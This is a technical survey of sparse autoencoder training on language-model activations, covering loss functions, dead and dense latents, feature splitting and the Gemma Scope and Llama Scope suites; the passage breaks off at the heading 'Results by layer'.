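# How sparse autoencoder training varies across layers and model families

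## What a sparse autoencoder is and how its training is judged

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It takes one activation vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and outputs an approximate copy built as a weighted sum of a few directions from a much larger dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person could name, such as a language, a topic or a word's first letter. Single neurons often can't be labeled this way, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

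In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer. Anthropic's summary of the work reports more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons. Other groups have since trained SAEs on every layer of models with dozens of layers, and the same training recipe gives different results across layers and models. Some SAEs have many features that never fire, others have features that fire almost constantly, and SAEs also differ in how accurately they reconstruct the model's activations.

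### The transformer layer and its three sites

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. After the last layer, the model uses the accumulated sum to predict the next token.

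This gives three natural places, or sites, at which to read activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained SAEs at all three in every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models:

- the attention output, which joins the outputs of all the attention heads before the layer's final linear map mixes them;
- the MLP output;
- the residual stream just after the layer has added its MLP output.

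The attention and MLP sites carry one layer's contribution, while the residual stream carries the sum of contributions from all layers so far and is the only channel from earlier layers to later ones. Many SAE studies use only the residual stream. Layer numbers usually start at zero, so a "layer 12" residual SAE works on the stream after the thirteenth layer.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Write x for an activation vector with n entries. The SAE has an encoder, which produces a longer vector f(x) with M entries, and a decoder, which turns f(x) back into an estimate x̂ of the original:

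```
f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂    = W_dec f(x) + b_dec
```

Here W_enc and W_dec are learned weight matrices, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets many entries to zero and leaves none negative. Each of the M hidden units is called a latent. A latent's column in W_dec is its direction in the dictionary, and its entry in f(x) is the amount of that direction in the copy. Lieberum and colleagues use "feature" only for the concept that a latent may or may not represent, a distinction earlier papers did not usually make.

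Training minimises the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². It must also limit how many latents are active at once, because an autoencoder that can activate about as many latents as x has entries can trivially copy x without learning a useful dictionary. Researchers enforce this limit in three main ways.

**L1 penalty.** The original SAEs use the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, and add a penalty on the sum of the latents' values:

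```
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i
```

The sparsity coefficient λ sets how heavily the loss weights sparsity against accuracy. The penalty depends on the size of each active latent as well as on the number of them. For a single latent whose direction has length 1 and whose correct value is a, the loss (a − f)² + λf is lowest at f = a − λ/2, so the latent always comes out too small. Training can also lower the penalty without changing the copy or the number of active latents, by shrinking the encoder weights and enlarging the decoder weights to match, as *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes. The usual way to prevent this rescaling is to hold every decoder direction at length 1. An alternative is to multiply each latent's value by the length of its direction before taking the penalty.

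**TopK.** In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their encoder keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the main loss is just the reconstruction error. The researcher picks k directly instead of tuning λ, but k is the same for every token, whether its activation is simple or complicated. Gao and colleagues also added an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which trains latents that have stopped firing to reconstruct the error left by the others.

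**JumpReLU with an L0 penalty.** Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave each latent its own threshold θ. A value above θ passes through unchanged and a value below it becomes zero. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents, whatever their size:

```
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of nonzero f_i)
```

In the one-latent case, keeping the latent adds λ to the loss and dropping it adds a², so the best rule is to keep it at its full value whenever a² exceeds λ. The number of active latents changes in jumps, so its ordinary gradient gives no information about which way to move the threshold θ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use a substitute gradient whenever a latent's value falls within a narrow window around θ. On average, this moves θ towards the point where the reconstruction error added by dropping borderline activations equals λ. A variant of the penalty pushes the number of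 active latents towards a chosen target. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used a version of it in *Gemma Scope 2* for their SAEs on the later Gemma 3 models.

In both penalised versions, the effect of λ depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation doubles, a² quadruples while λ stays the same, so more latents stay active. Lieberum and colleagues note that raw activation norms can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so they rescale the activations at each site to a common average size before training.

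### Width, L0 and density

The width of an SAE is its number of latents, M, and its expansion factor is M divided by the activation dimension n. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. TopK fixes L0 in advance, while with a plain λ penalty it depends on training and is measured afterwards. The density of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which it fires. The densities of all latents sum to L0, so the average density is L0 divided by width.

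Width counts every latent, including any that do nothing. L0 is an average, so an L0 of 50 could mean fifty fairly specific latents on each token, or thirty that are always on and twenty that distinguish one token from another. A histogram of firing densities separates these cases, but its low end depends on how much text the researcher sampled. Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted firings over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and called a latent dead if it fired on fewer than one token in ten million, which in a sample of that size means at most once. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, reports latents that count as dead under its window but still fire occasionally. Dead-latent figures from studies with different windows are therefore not directly comparable.

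### Reconstruction error and delta loss

Raw squared error is hard to compare between layers because it grows with the activations. The standard remedy is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

```
FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²
```

The vector x̄ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than always predicting the mean. Some papers call the same ratio normalised error or normalised loss. Papers that use the same name may scale the activations differently. Gao and colleagues first scale every activation vector to length 1, which gives each token equal weight, while Lieberum and colleagues divide all the vectors at a site by one number, so tokens with large activations still count for more.

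FVU also gives more weight to directions that carry more variance. Delisle and Tan (2026) show how misleading this can be in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Let w be the share of variance along the first principal component (PC1), the single direction that carries the most. If the SAE reproduces PC1 almost perfectly, nearly all of its error lies outside PC1, and the FVU there is roughly the reported FVU divided by 1 − w. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

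FVU also doesn't measure how the language model uses the activation. An error in a direction that later layers don't use counts as much as an equal error in one they depend on. Delta loss accounts for this difference. It is the rise in the language model's cross-entropy, the usual measure of how badly it predicts the next token, when x̂ replaces x.

Comparing delta loss between sites can also be misleading. Lieberum and colleagues found it consistently higher for residual-stream SAEs than for attention or MLP SAEs, although FVU was roughly comparable across the three. They conjecture that one sublayer's output is usually a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in it does little damage to later computation. A low delta loss at an MLP site may therefore reflect the site more than the quality of the SAE. In their SAEs for the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, reconstruction error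 also starts near zero on the first few tokens of a sequence and climbs quickly, so evaluating on short texts should make an SAE look better than it would on longer ones.

Older papers often report "loss recovered" instead. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) defines this as (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀), where H is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the SAE in place, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. Zeroing the residual stream damages the model's predictions so badly that almost any SAE scores well by comparison. An SAE with 16 million latents that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with it in place GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

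Error falls as L0 rises, so neither number means much without the other, and papers usually plot one against the other for a range of λ or k. A better curve does not guarantee a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible vector, but it would be uninformative. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat a good curve as necessary but not sufficient for a good dictionary. In 2025, McDougall and colleagues still saw no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

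### Dead latents, dense latents, splitting and absorption

Four kinds of failure, or apparent failure, come up repeatedly when researchers compare layers and models.

A dead latent is one that has not fired over a long window of text, often 10 million tokens. It takes up memory and adds nothing to the reconstruction.

A dense latent fires on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) sets the threshold at more than 10%. Dense latents are few, but they are hard to interpret from the tokens they fire on.

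Feature splitting occurs when several more specific latents in a wider SAE replace a single latent from a narrower one. Lieberum and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the extra latents in a wider SAE do not always represent new features.

Feature absorption happens when a general latent fails to fire on some cases because a more specific latent has taken over its direction. In an illustration from Karvonen and colleagues, a latent for words that start with S fires on 95% of them but not on an arbitrary 5%.

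### A worked example

The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so an SAE with 16,384 latents has an expansion factor of 7.1. If its L0 is 50, the average density is 50/16,384, or 0.3%, which means each latent is active on about one token in 330 on average.

If 30% of the latents are dead, 4,915 are lost and 11,469 remain, so the working expansion factor is 5.0. The 50 active latents per token then come from a smaller pool, which raises the average density among live latents to 0.44%.

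Dense latents use up part of the L0, the average number of latents active on each token. If the L0 is 50, twenty latents that each fire on 40% of tokens contribute 8, and all the other latents contribute the remaining 42.

Dead latents matter more when their share varies between layers. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 425,984 latents in a set of residual-stream SAEs with one SAE per layer, or 16,384 latents each. If one layer had no dead latents and another had 60%, the two SAEs would have the same nominal width, but their expansion factors would be 7.1 and 2.8 when counting only live latents. A difference in their reconstruction error could then come from the activations, the dead latents, or both.

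### The models

Most of the evidence on these differences comes from a few openly available model families. The number after each model's name is its approximate parameter count, in millions (M) or billions (B).

| Family | Developer | Models, with number of layers | Residual-stream dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | small (12) | 768 |
| Pythia | EleutherAI | 70M (6), 160M (12), 1.4B (24), 6.9B (32) | 512 to 4,096 |
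| Gemma 2 | Google | 2B (26), 9B (42), 27B (46) | 2,304 to 4,608 |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 270M (18), 1B (26), 4B (34), 12B (48), 27B (62) | 640 to 5,376 |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | 8B (32), 70B (80) | 4,096 and 8,192 |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | 7B (28) | 3,584 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1.7B (28), 8B (36), 30B-A3B (48) | 2,048 and 4,096 |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 2B (24), 9B (32), 27B (64), 35B-A3B (40) | 2,048 to 5,120 |

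The two models marked A3B are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network.

Using "the same recipe" on models of different sizes can mean keeping either the number of latents or the expansion factor fixed. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The larger model has 3,584 dimensions, so the expansion factor falls from 7.1 to 4.6. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) instead kept the expansion factor at 16 for every model that is not a mixture of experts, so the width grew from about 32,000 to about 80,000 latents. They set k to 50 or 100 throughout, so at either setting a smaller fraction of the dictionary is active in the larger models. This ambiguity doesn't arise within a single model, because every layer's residual stream has the same dimension. Researchers can keep the width, sparsity setting and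 loss fixed, change only the layer, and measure the effect on dead and dense latents, reconstruction error, splitting and absorption. When they compare models, the results depend partly on which of these quantities they held fixed.

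## Recipes tuned on one layer at a time, 2023 to mid-2024

In the autumn of 2023, two groups published SAEs for language models within weeks of each other. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a post by a member of one group, says that both followed an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. One group worked mainly on the residual stream of models with many layers and had trouble with the MLPs, while the other worked on an MLP in a one-layer model and had much less trouble. The first ideas about how SAEs behave at different layers and sites therefore came from two projects that also differed in data, training method and model.

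### Pythia: the residual stream against the MLP

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and a 1,024-dimensional stream. They also trained SAEs on the activations of the MLPs' hidden neurons, which come before the MLP output that later suites use.

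These SAEs had a ReLU, an L1 penalty and tied weights, meaning the encoder matrix was the transpose of the decoder matrix. Each latent therefore used the same direction to detect a feature and to reconstruct the activation vector. Training used 5 to 50 million activation vectors and took under an hour on one GPU.

Many more latents died in SAEs trained on the MLP neurons than in those trained on the residual stream. Cunningham and colleagues counted a latent as active if it fired more than 10 times in 10 million tokens. On the residual stream, with a suitable sparsity coefficient λ, they could make the SAE at least four times as wide as the activation before latents began to die. On the MLP neurons, so many died that there were sometimes fewer active latents than neurons. In an SAE with two latents per neuron, fewer than half the latents might fire often enough for the group to label them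 automatically. In the early MLP layers, though, a large fraction of latents stayed active.

The sparsity penalty can't be the whole explanation, because many MLP latents were dead even at λ = 0. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that the MLP's nonlinearity leaves a large part of the activation space empty, so a latent can easily get stuck where it hardly ever fires. A latent that doesn't fire gets no gradient and can't move back. They kept more latents alive by untying the encoder from the decoder, and they planned to reinitialise dead latents in future work. They settled on sparsity coefficients of 0.00086 for the residual stream and 0.00032 for the MLP.

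Reconstruction was far from perfect even on the easier site. Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so this is a delta loss of ln(40/25), or about 0.47. The group reported this result only for layer 2, as an example, so delta loss can't be compared across depths.

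They did compare interpretability across depths. GPT-4 wrote a description of each latent from passages where it fired, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages. With λ and the expansion factor held fixed, the SAE latents scored well above the alternatives in early layers of the residual stream, but the advantage shrank with depth. At layer 4 they scored about the same as independent component analysis, an older method that finds directions with strongly non-Gaussian activity. In the last layer they scored barely better than the alternatives.

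Cunningham and colleagues gave two possible explanations for this decline. SAEs might work less well in later layers, or the scoring might underrate later features because they are more complex and often make most sense through their effect on the output, which the scoring ignored. A third possibility is that the later SAEs were badly tuned, since a fixed λ need not give the same L0 at every layer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The group did conclude that its training pipeline suited the residual stream but could not reliably learn overcomplete dictionaries, ones with more live latents than dimensions, in the middle layers' MLPs. It attributed this failure to the pipeline, so better training might fix it.

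### A one-layer model and the resampling of dead latents

Bricken and colleagues also trained on MLP neurons, using a one-layer transformer. They chose a single layer partly because a small model probably has fewer features, which a small dictionary might cover, and partly because the features of its only MLP affect the output almost linearly. They acknowledged that this near-linearity might make their results less likely to hold in deeper models, but were reassured that other researchers had also found interpretable features using SAEs on multilayer transformers.

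They handled dead latents by resampling them, which means reinitializing each one using an input that the SAE reconstructs badly.

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every latent that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on a random set of 819,200 activation vectors.
3. Give each vector a probability of selection proportional to the square of its loss, so that a vector with three times the loss is nine times as likely to be picked.
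4. For each dead latent, draw one vector with these probabilities, scale it to length 1 and make it the latent's decoder direction.
5. Point the latent's encoder weights the same way, at 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' encoder weights, and set its encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimiser's stored state for every weight and bias that has changed.

The small encoder weights in the fifth step make the new latent fire weakly at first, and only on inputs like the one it came from, which limits the disturbance to the rest of the SAE. This method worked better than leaving dead latents alone or giving them new random weights. It still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training diverged when resampling was too frequent. Each training step used 8,192 vectors, so a latent had to be inactive for about 102 million vectors before it could be resampled. The last resampling came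 100,000 steps into a run of one million, and latents that died after that were not revived.

In the SAE that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely, 168 of the 4,096 latents (4%) never fired on 100 million tokens, and another 292 (7%) fired on fewer than one token in a million. Those 292 belonged to what they called the ultralow density cluster, a separate hump at the far left of the density histogram. Almost no latent in this cluster was interpretable, and with longer training more of them stopped firing altogether. The group concluded that the cluster came from SAE training, not from the transformer itself.

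Similarly, their list of things that affect the number of dead latents includes a learning rate that is too high, a batch that is too small, repetitive data, too many training steps and the choice of optimiser, all of which are training choices. Because they studied only one layer of one model, they could not see whether the layer had an effect.

*Towards Monosemanticity* reported far fewer dead latents than Cunningham and colleagues did on what looks like the same site, with an SAE eight times as wide as the MLP. The recipe may explain part of the improvement. It used untied weights, resampling and 8 billion activation vectors, at least 160 times as many as in the Pythia runs. The layer may also have been easier, because the only MLP in a one-layer model is also the first one, and the early MLPs in Pythia had given little trouble. The two papers together don't show how much each factor contributed.

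Their loss function was another reason λ would not carry over. It averaged the squared error over the n entries of the activation vector but summed the penalty over the latents. In the one-latent case, this changes the latent's best value from a − λ/2 to a − nλ/2, so at the same λ, the penalty shrinks the latent twice as much at a site with twice as many dimensions.

### The first account of feature splitting

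Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting after training SAEs of increasing width on the same MLP. For example, the SAE with 512 latents had one that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

One of the three latents fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that decode to readable ASCII text. The split between letters and digits followed from the tokenizer, which would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. After a single-digit token, the next token is therefore unlikely to begin with another digit, and the digit latent did predict digits much less strongly. The finer latents thus captured a difference that the model used in its predictions.

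Latents could merge as well as split as the SAE grew wider, so splitting did not form a neat tree. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose split into versions for machine learning, abstract algebra, and gravitation and field theory, each of which made different nouns more likely as the next word.

Bricken and colleagues also noticed that some latents missed a few examples of a subject they otherwise tracked well. The main latent for Arabic script failed to fire on several examples of the prefix "al-", and another Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. They treated this as part of splitting, though it resembles what later researchers called feature absorption.

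They conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which an SAE of unlimited width would find, and that many of these features lie in tight clusters of similar directions. A narrow SAE would cover each cluster with one broad latent, and a wider one would split it into more specific latents. If that is right, they argued, finding the correct number of latents matters less than it seems, and a narrow SAE gives a useful summary of a large model. That view gave little reason to expect one width to work well at one layer and badly at the next, but the evidence for it came from a single MLP.

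### Nanda's replication and the shared encoder direction

Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) repeated the experiment on another one-layer model, which had 2,048 MLP neurons and used GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. He trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on 2 billion tokens, giving it the same expansion factor of 8 as the SAE that Bricken and colleagues had studied most closely. His first few attempts had failed because λ was too high, which left almost every latent dead.

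The working SAE had no dead latents, but about 60% fell into an ultra-low-frequency cluster, defined as latents that fire on fewer than one token in 10,000. Removing them lowered the share of loss recovered only from 92% to 91%. The other 40% were about 6,550 latents, so the effective expansion factor was about 3.2.

Nanda compared his 60% share of rare latents with the 7% that Bricken and colleagues had found, and suggested that the gap might come from his simpler resampling, which only gave latents new random weights. The cut-offs also differed. Nanda counted latents as rare if they fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, while Bricken and colleagues used one in a million. He reports that his rare latents fired more often late in training, until most fired on between one token in 30,000 and one in 10,000. Few of those would have counted as rare under the lower cut-off.

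The latents in the cluster had nearly identical encoder directions, but their decoder directions had almost nothing in common. Of the encoder directions, 97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their average. On one input, 95% of the rare latents fired together. A second SAE trained with a different random seed had nearly the same average encoder direction (cosine similarity 0.96), so Nanda suspected that the direction reflected something real in the transformer, but he could not work out what it meant. When he forced a new SAE to keep its weights orthogonal to this direction, another cluster formed around a different one.

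A commenter on the post proposed that these latents were gradually dying. A useless latent does the least harm by firing as rarely as possible, so its encoder needs a direction along which nearly all the data lies on one side of the threshold. Many useless latents would then converge on the same direction, whatever the seed. Because a latent's weights change only when it fires, the process slows as firing becomes rarer, so even a long run could end with latents that fire rarely but are not quite dead.

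Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal research notes from that February, gave a more specific account. Some MLP neurons are only weakly active across the whole dataset. The SAE subtracts a learned offset from the activation before encoding it, which leaves a nearly constant nonzero value at each of these neurons. An encoder weight of the opposite sign turns that value into a negative contribution to the latent, so gradients that push useless latents towards inactivity push these weights in the same direction for all of them. This account would also fit another of the commenter's observations, that biases in Nanda's cluster were no more negative than elsewhere, because the weights could already be acting as a negative bias.

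Anthropic therefore saw the cluster as another case of the L1 penalty suppressing latents before they learn a useful direction. This explained why the direction was consistent across seeds without implying that it meant anything in the language model. It also made dead latents look even more like a training problem, although it did not explain why Cunningham and colleagues had seen dead latents at λ = 0.

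In a comment under his post, Nanda reported using the same settings on a two-layer model. This time he got truly dead latents and few ultra-rare ones, but one of the SAEs, which he thought was the one for the final layer, had no dead latents. He had also switched from MLP neurons to MLP outputs, so either change could explain the difference from his one-layer result. The switch doesn't explain the difference between the two-layer model's own SAEs, though. This is only a remark without counts, but it describes one recipe giving different results in different layers of the same model.

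### From small models to Claude 3 Sonnet

By early 2024, researchers were applying the recipe to deeper models. Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) released SAEs for every layer of GPT2-Small's residual stream. Bloom found it especially useful to choose the initialisation carefully, increase the learning rate gradually at the start, and use ghost gradients ("ghost grads"), an extra training signal that pushes dead latents towards reconstructing what the live ones miss.

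Ghost gradients had come from Anthropic, which was already more cautious about them in its February notes. They had been a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger models. The team also found a bug that had applied the ghost gradient signal to every latent at the start of training, and fixing it made the training loss worse. The team said it didn't understand well when or why the method helped, and it revised its view again the next month. Still, this was direct evidence that a remedy tuned on a one-layer model could lose its effect on larger ones.

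In the same notes, Anthropic reports replacing the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, which levels off for large values and so stops shrinking strongly active latents. The new SAEs recovered more of the model's loss at a given L0, often by a wide margin, but were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced this to an increase in high-frequency latents, some of which fired on more than 10% of tokens. Stronger penalties did not remove them, and the team set the method aside.

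Anthropic then trained much larger SAEs on the residual stream at a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized production model at the time. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of the largest SAE's 34 million latents were alive, which means about 65% were dead. They cite this as an example of a general pattern that larger SAEs have a larger share of dead latents. Because the Sonnet figure comes from one layer, it can't show whether depth also matters.

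### TopK, matched initialisation and AuxK

Gao and colleagues set out to remove this obstacle. They also worked at one depth per model. They read the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network in GPT-4 and a series of smaller models with the same architecture, and at layer 8 in GPT-2 small, which is two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through, depending on how one counts. They wanted a layer near the end, which should contain many features, but not so near that it would be specialised for predicting the next token.

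Besides the TopK activation, their recipe had two measures against dead latents. The first was to start each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. Unlike the tied weights of Cunningham and colleagues, the two could diverge during training. To see why this could help, suppose the current reconstruction is zero and a latent with unit decoder direction d fires with a small value c. The squared error changes by c² − 2c(d·x). If the encoder points along d and has no bias, the latent fires only when d·x is positive, so a small enough c always reduces the error. If the encoder and decoder directions are unrelated, d·x is negative about half the time, and firing then increases the error.

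The second measure was the AuxK loss. TopK sends no gradient to a latent outside the k largest, so a latent that never gets into that group can't improve. AuxK gives it a separate task:

```
e    = x − x̂                     (the error left by the live latents)
ê    = W_dec z                    (z keeps the k_aux largest dead latents)
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α ‖e − ê‖²
```

Gao and colleagues typically used the 10-million-token window to mark latents as dead, and set k_aux to 512 and α to 1/32. A dead latent rejoins the main reconstruction once it enters the top k on some token. The additional loss adds only about 10% to the computation because it reuses the encoder's output. It applies throughout training, whereas Bricken and colleagues resampled four times.

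Without either measure, up to 90% of latents died on GPT-2 small, with 2 million latents and k = 32. In that same setting, using either measure or both usually made the number of dead latents fall during training after an early spike. With both, only 7% of latents were dead in the SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, but the difference between 90% and 7% doesn't isolate the effect of the measures because the model and SAE size also changed.

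Older remedies could also reduce dead latents. As baselines, Gao and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small with four rounds of resampling, and on GPT-4 with a sparsity penalty that increased gradually over the first 5% of training. These SAEs generally had no more dead latents than the TopK SAEs. Several unrelated changes to training could therefore reduce the number of dead latents, which was good evidence that training had caused many of them at these layers, but weaker evidence about layers where nobody had tried those changes.

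### A scaling law from one depth

With few dead latents, Gao and colleagues could ask how the reconstruction error depends on width and sparsity. They trained SAEs on GPT-4 until the error stopped improving, and fitted one formula to the results. With M for the width and natural logarithms, it reads:

```
L(M, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln M − 0.042 ln k · ln M)
          + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)
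```

L is the FVU. The first term falls as the SAE gets wider. For a fixed k it is a power of M with exponent −0.017 − 0.042 ln k, so width helps more when more latents are active. The second term doesn't contain M at all. It is a floor that no amount of width removes. The formula gives these values:

| | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of M in the first term | −0.16 | −0.22 |
| Error with 131,072 latents | 0.42 | 0.34 |
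| Error with 1,048,576 latents | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Floor | 0.20 | 0.18 |

At k = 32, increasing the number of latents eightfold reduces the error by only about a seventh, and nearly half of the error at the smaller width is a floor that adding latents would not remove. Gao and colleagues had not been sure beforehand that there should be a floor. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise, which is much harder for a dictionary to model. The scaling law holds only while k is small compared with the activation dimension.

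If part of the floor comes from noise or some other kind of structure in the activations, there is no obvious reason for it to be the same at every layer. The exponents could also vary by layer. The GPT-4 fit can't be used to test either possibility, because every SAE in it was trained on the same layer.

Training settings also had to change with the SAE's width, M. The largest learning rate at which training converged fell in proportion to 1/√M, so quadrupling the width halved it. The best learning rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for minimizing error with a fixed amount of compute. The number of tokens needed to converge grew roughly as M^0.6 on GPT-2 small and M^0.65 on GPT-4, although the individual fits were noisy. At those rates, an SAE eight times as wide needs about 3.5 to 4 times as many tokens.

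A fixed recipe is risky even within one layer. Bricken and colleagues listed a high learning rate among the causes of dead latents, and Gao and colleagues noticed anecdotally that lowering it reduced the number of dead latents. Widening an SAE while keeping the old learning rate and token budget may therefore lead to more dead latents and a higher error than that width requires.

The last comparison used language models of different sizes from the GPT-4 series. With k fixed at 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the SAE grew. Larger models may represent more features, or they may have more features active on each token, so that an SAE with the same k leaves out more of them. Holding k constant doesn't show which explanation is right, but either way a width that worked for a small model would leave a higher error on a larger one.

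### The working assumption in mid-2024

Gao and colleagues introduced their method as a reliable way to train wide SAEs with few dead latents on "the activations of any language model". They had good results on two model families and reported that the findings they checked on both were qualitatively similar. Dead latents now seemed to be a training problem with a known fix. Gao and colleagues had fitted their scaling law at a single depth and did not claim that it covered others, but researchers could reasonably hope that one law, perhaps with new constants for each model, might hold everywhere. Researchers refitted the law at every layer in 2026, and by then they also had to explain why AuxK fails on some models.

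## Dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, 2024

Testing whether one recipe works at every layer requires training an SAE at each one, which takes a lot of compute on a large model. Bloom had done this for the residual stream of GPT2-Small. In the second half of 2024, two groups did it for much larger models and at several sites per layer. Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope, which has more than 400 SAEs counting each combination of model, layer, site and width once, or more than 2,000 counting each sparsity level separately. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, released 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B.

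### The two training set-ups

| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B at every layer, 27B at three layers | Llama-3.1-8B at every layer |
| Sites | Joined attention heads, MLP output, residual stream (27B: residual stream only) | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream, MLP transcoder |
| Widths | 16,384 and 65,536 (2B); 16,384 and 131,072 (9B); 131,072 (27B); up to about 1 million at a few layers | 32,768 and 131,072 |
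| Main expansion factors, residual stream | 7.1 and 28.4 (2B); 4.6 and 36.6 (9B) | 8 and 32 |
| Sparsity | JumpReLU, several values of λ | TopK with k = 50, then a fixed threshold |
| Training tokens per SAE | 4 billion at 16,384 latents, 16 billion at 1 million, 8 billion at other widths | No total stated |
| Training text | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data | SlimPajama, a public text collection |
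| Sequence length | 1,024 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Scale of activations | Mean squared length of 1 | Mean length of √n, here 64 |
| Learning rate | 0.00007 | 0.0008 |
| Number format | 32-bit | 16-bit |
| Dead latents by layer | No count | No count |

A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it is not an autoencoder. Llama Scope has one transcoder for each layer at each width, so 64 of its 256 dictionaries are transcoders and the other 192 are SAEs.

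Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, which let them train many SAEs on the same activations with different values of the sparsity penalty λ. Zhengfu He and colleagues lacked that much storage, so they generated activations during training and had to regenerate them for each new width at the same site. Their suite has a single sparsity level.

Gemma Scope comes close to testing one training recipe at every layer. Lieberum and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout, and the same window for the substitute gradient that trains the JumpReLU thresholds. They chose that window after trying several values across multiple layers and sites. Only the sparsity coefficient λ varied, and they released dictionaries for the whole range of values instead of picking one for each layer.

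### How Llama Scope changed TopK

Standard TopK ranks latents by their values and fixes every decoder direction at length 1. Llama Scope lets the lengths vary during training and ranks each latent by its value times the length of its direction, which is the size of its contribution to the reconstruction. Suppose latent A has a value of 3 and a direction of length 0.5, while latent B has a value of 2 and a direction of length 1. Ranking by value alone puts A first, but B contributes more (2 against 1.5), so Llama Scope ranks B first. Enlarging a latent's encoder weights and shrinking its decoder direction to match leaves the product unchanged, so a latent can't rise in the ranking that way.

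The usual way of keeping each direction's length at 1 also removes part of each gradient, and He and colleagues conjectured that this adds noise to the optimiser. A version they trained with fixed lengths explained at least 5 percentage points less of the variance, but they suspected it had bugs, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much letting the lengths vary helps. After training with variable lengths, they rescaled every direction to length 1 and adjusted the encoder to compensate.

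They also lowered k gradually, from 4,096, the dimension of the residual stream, to 50 over the first 10% of training steps. In a test on the residual stream at layer 15, almost all latents fired at least once per million tokens throughout training when k followed this schedule. With k fixed at 50, the latents didn't begin to activate until about a third of the way through. Both runs reached the same final error, so the schedule only saved time at that layer.

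Under TopK, a latent can stay off merely because others are stronger. As a final change after training, He and colleagues replaced this selection with a threshold set so that 50 latents fire on average, which turns the SAE into a JumpReLU SAE. This left L0 and reconstruction error almost unchanged on all 32 of the narrower residual-stream SAEs.

L0 can now vary with the text. On documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times the training length, L0 rose from 50 to 55, and the error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data.

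### Results by layer

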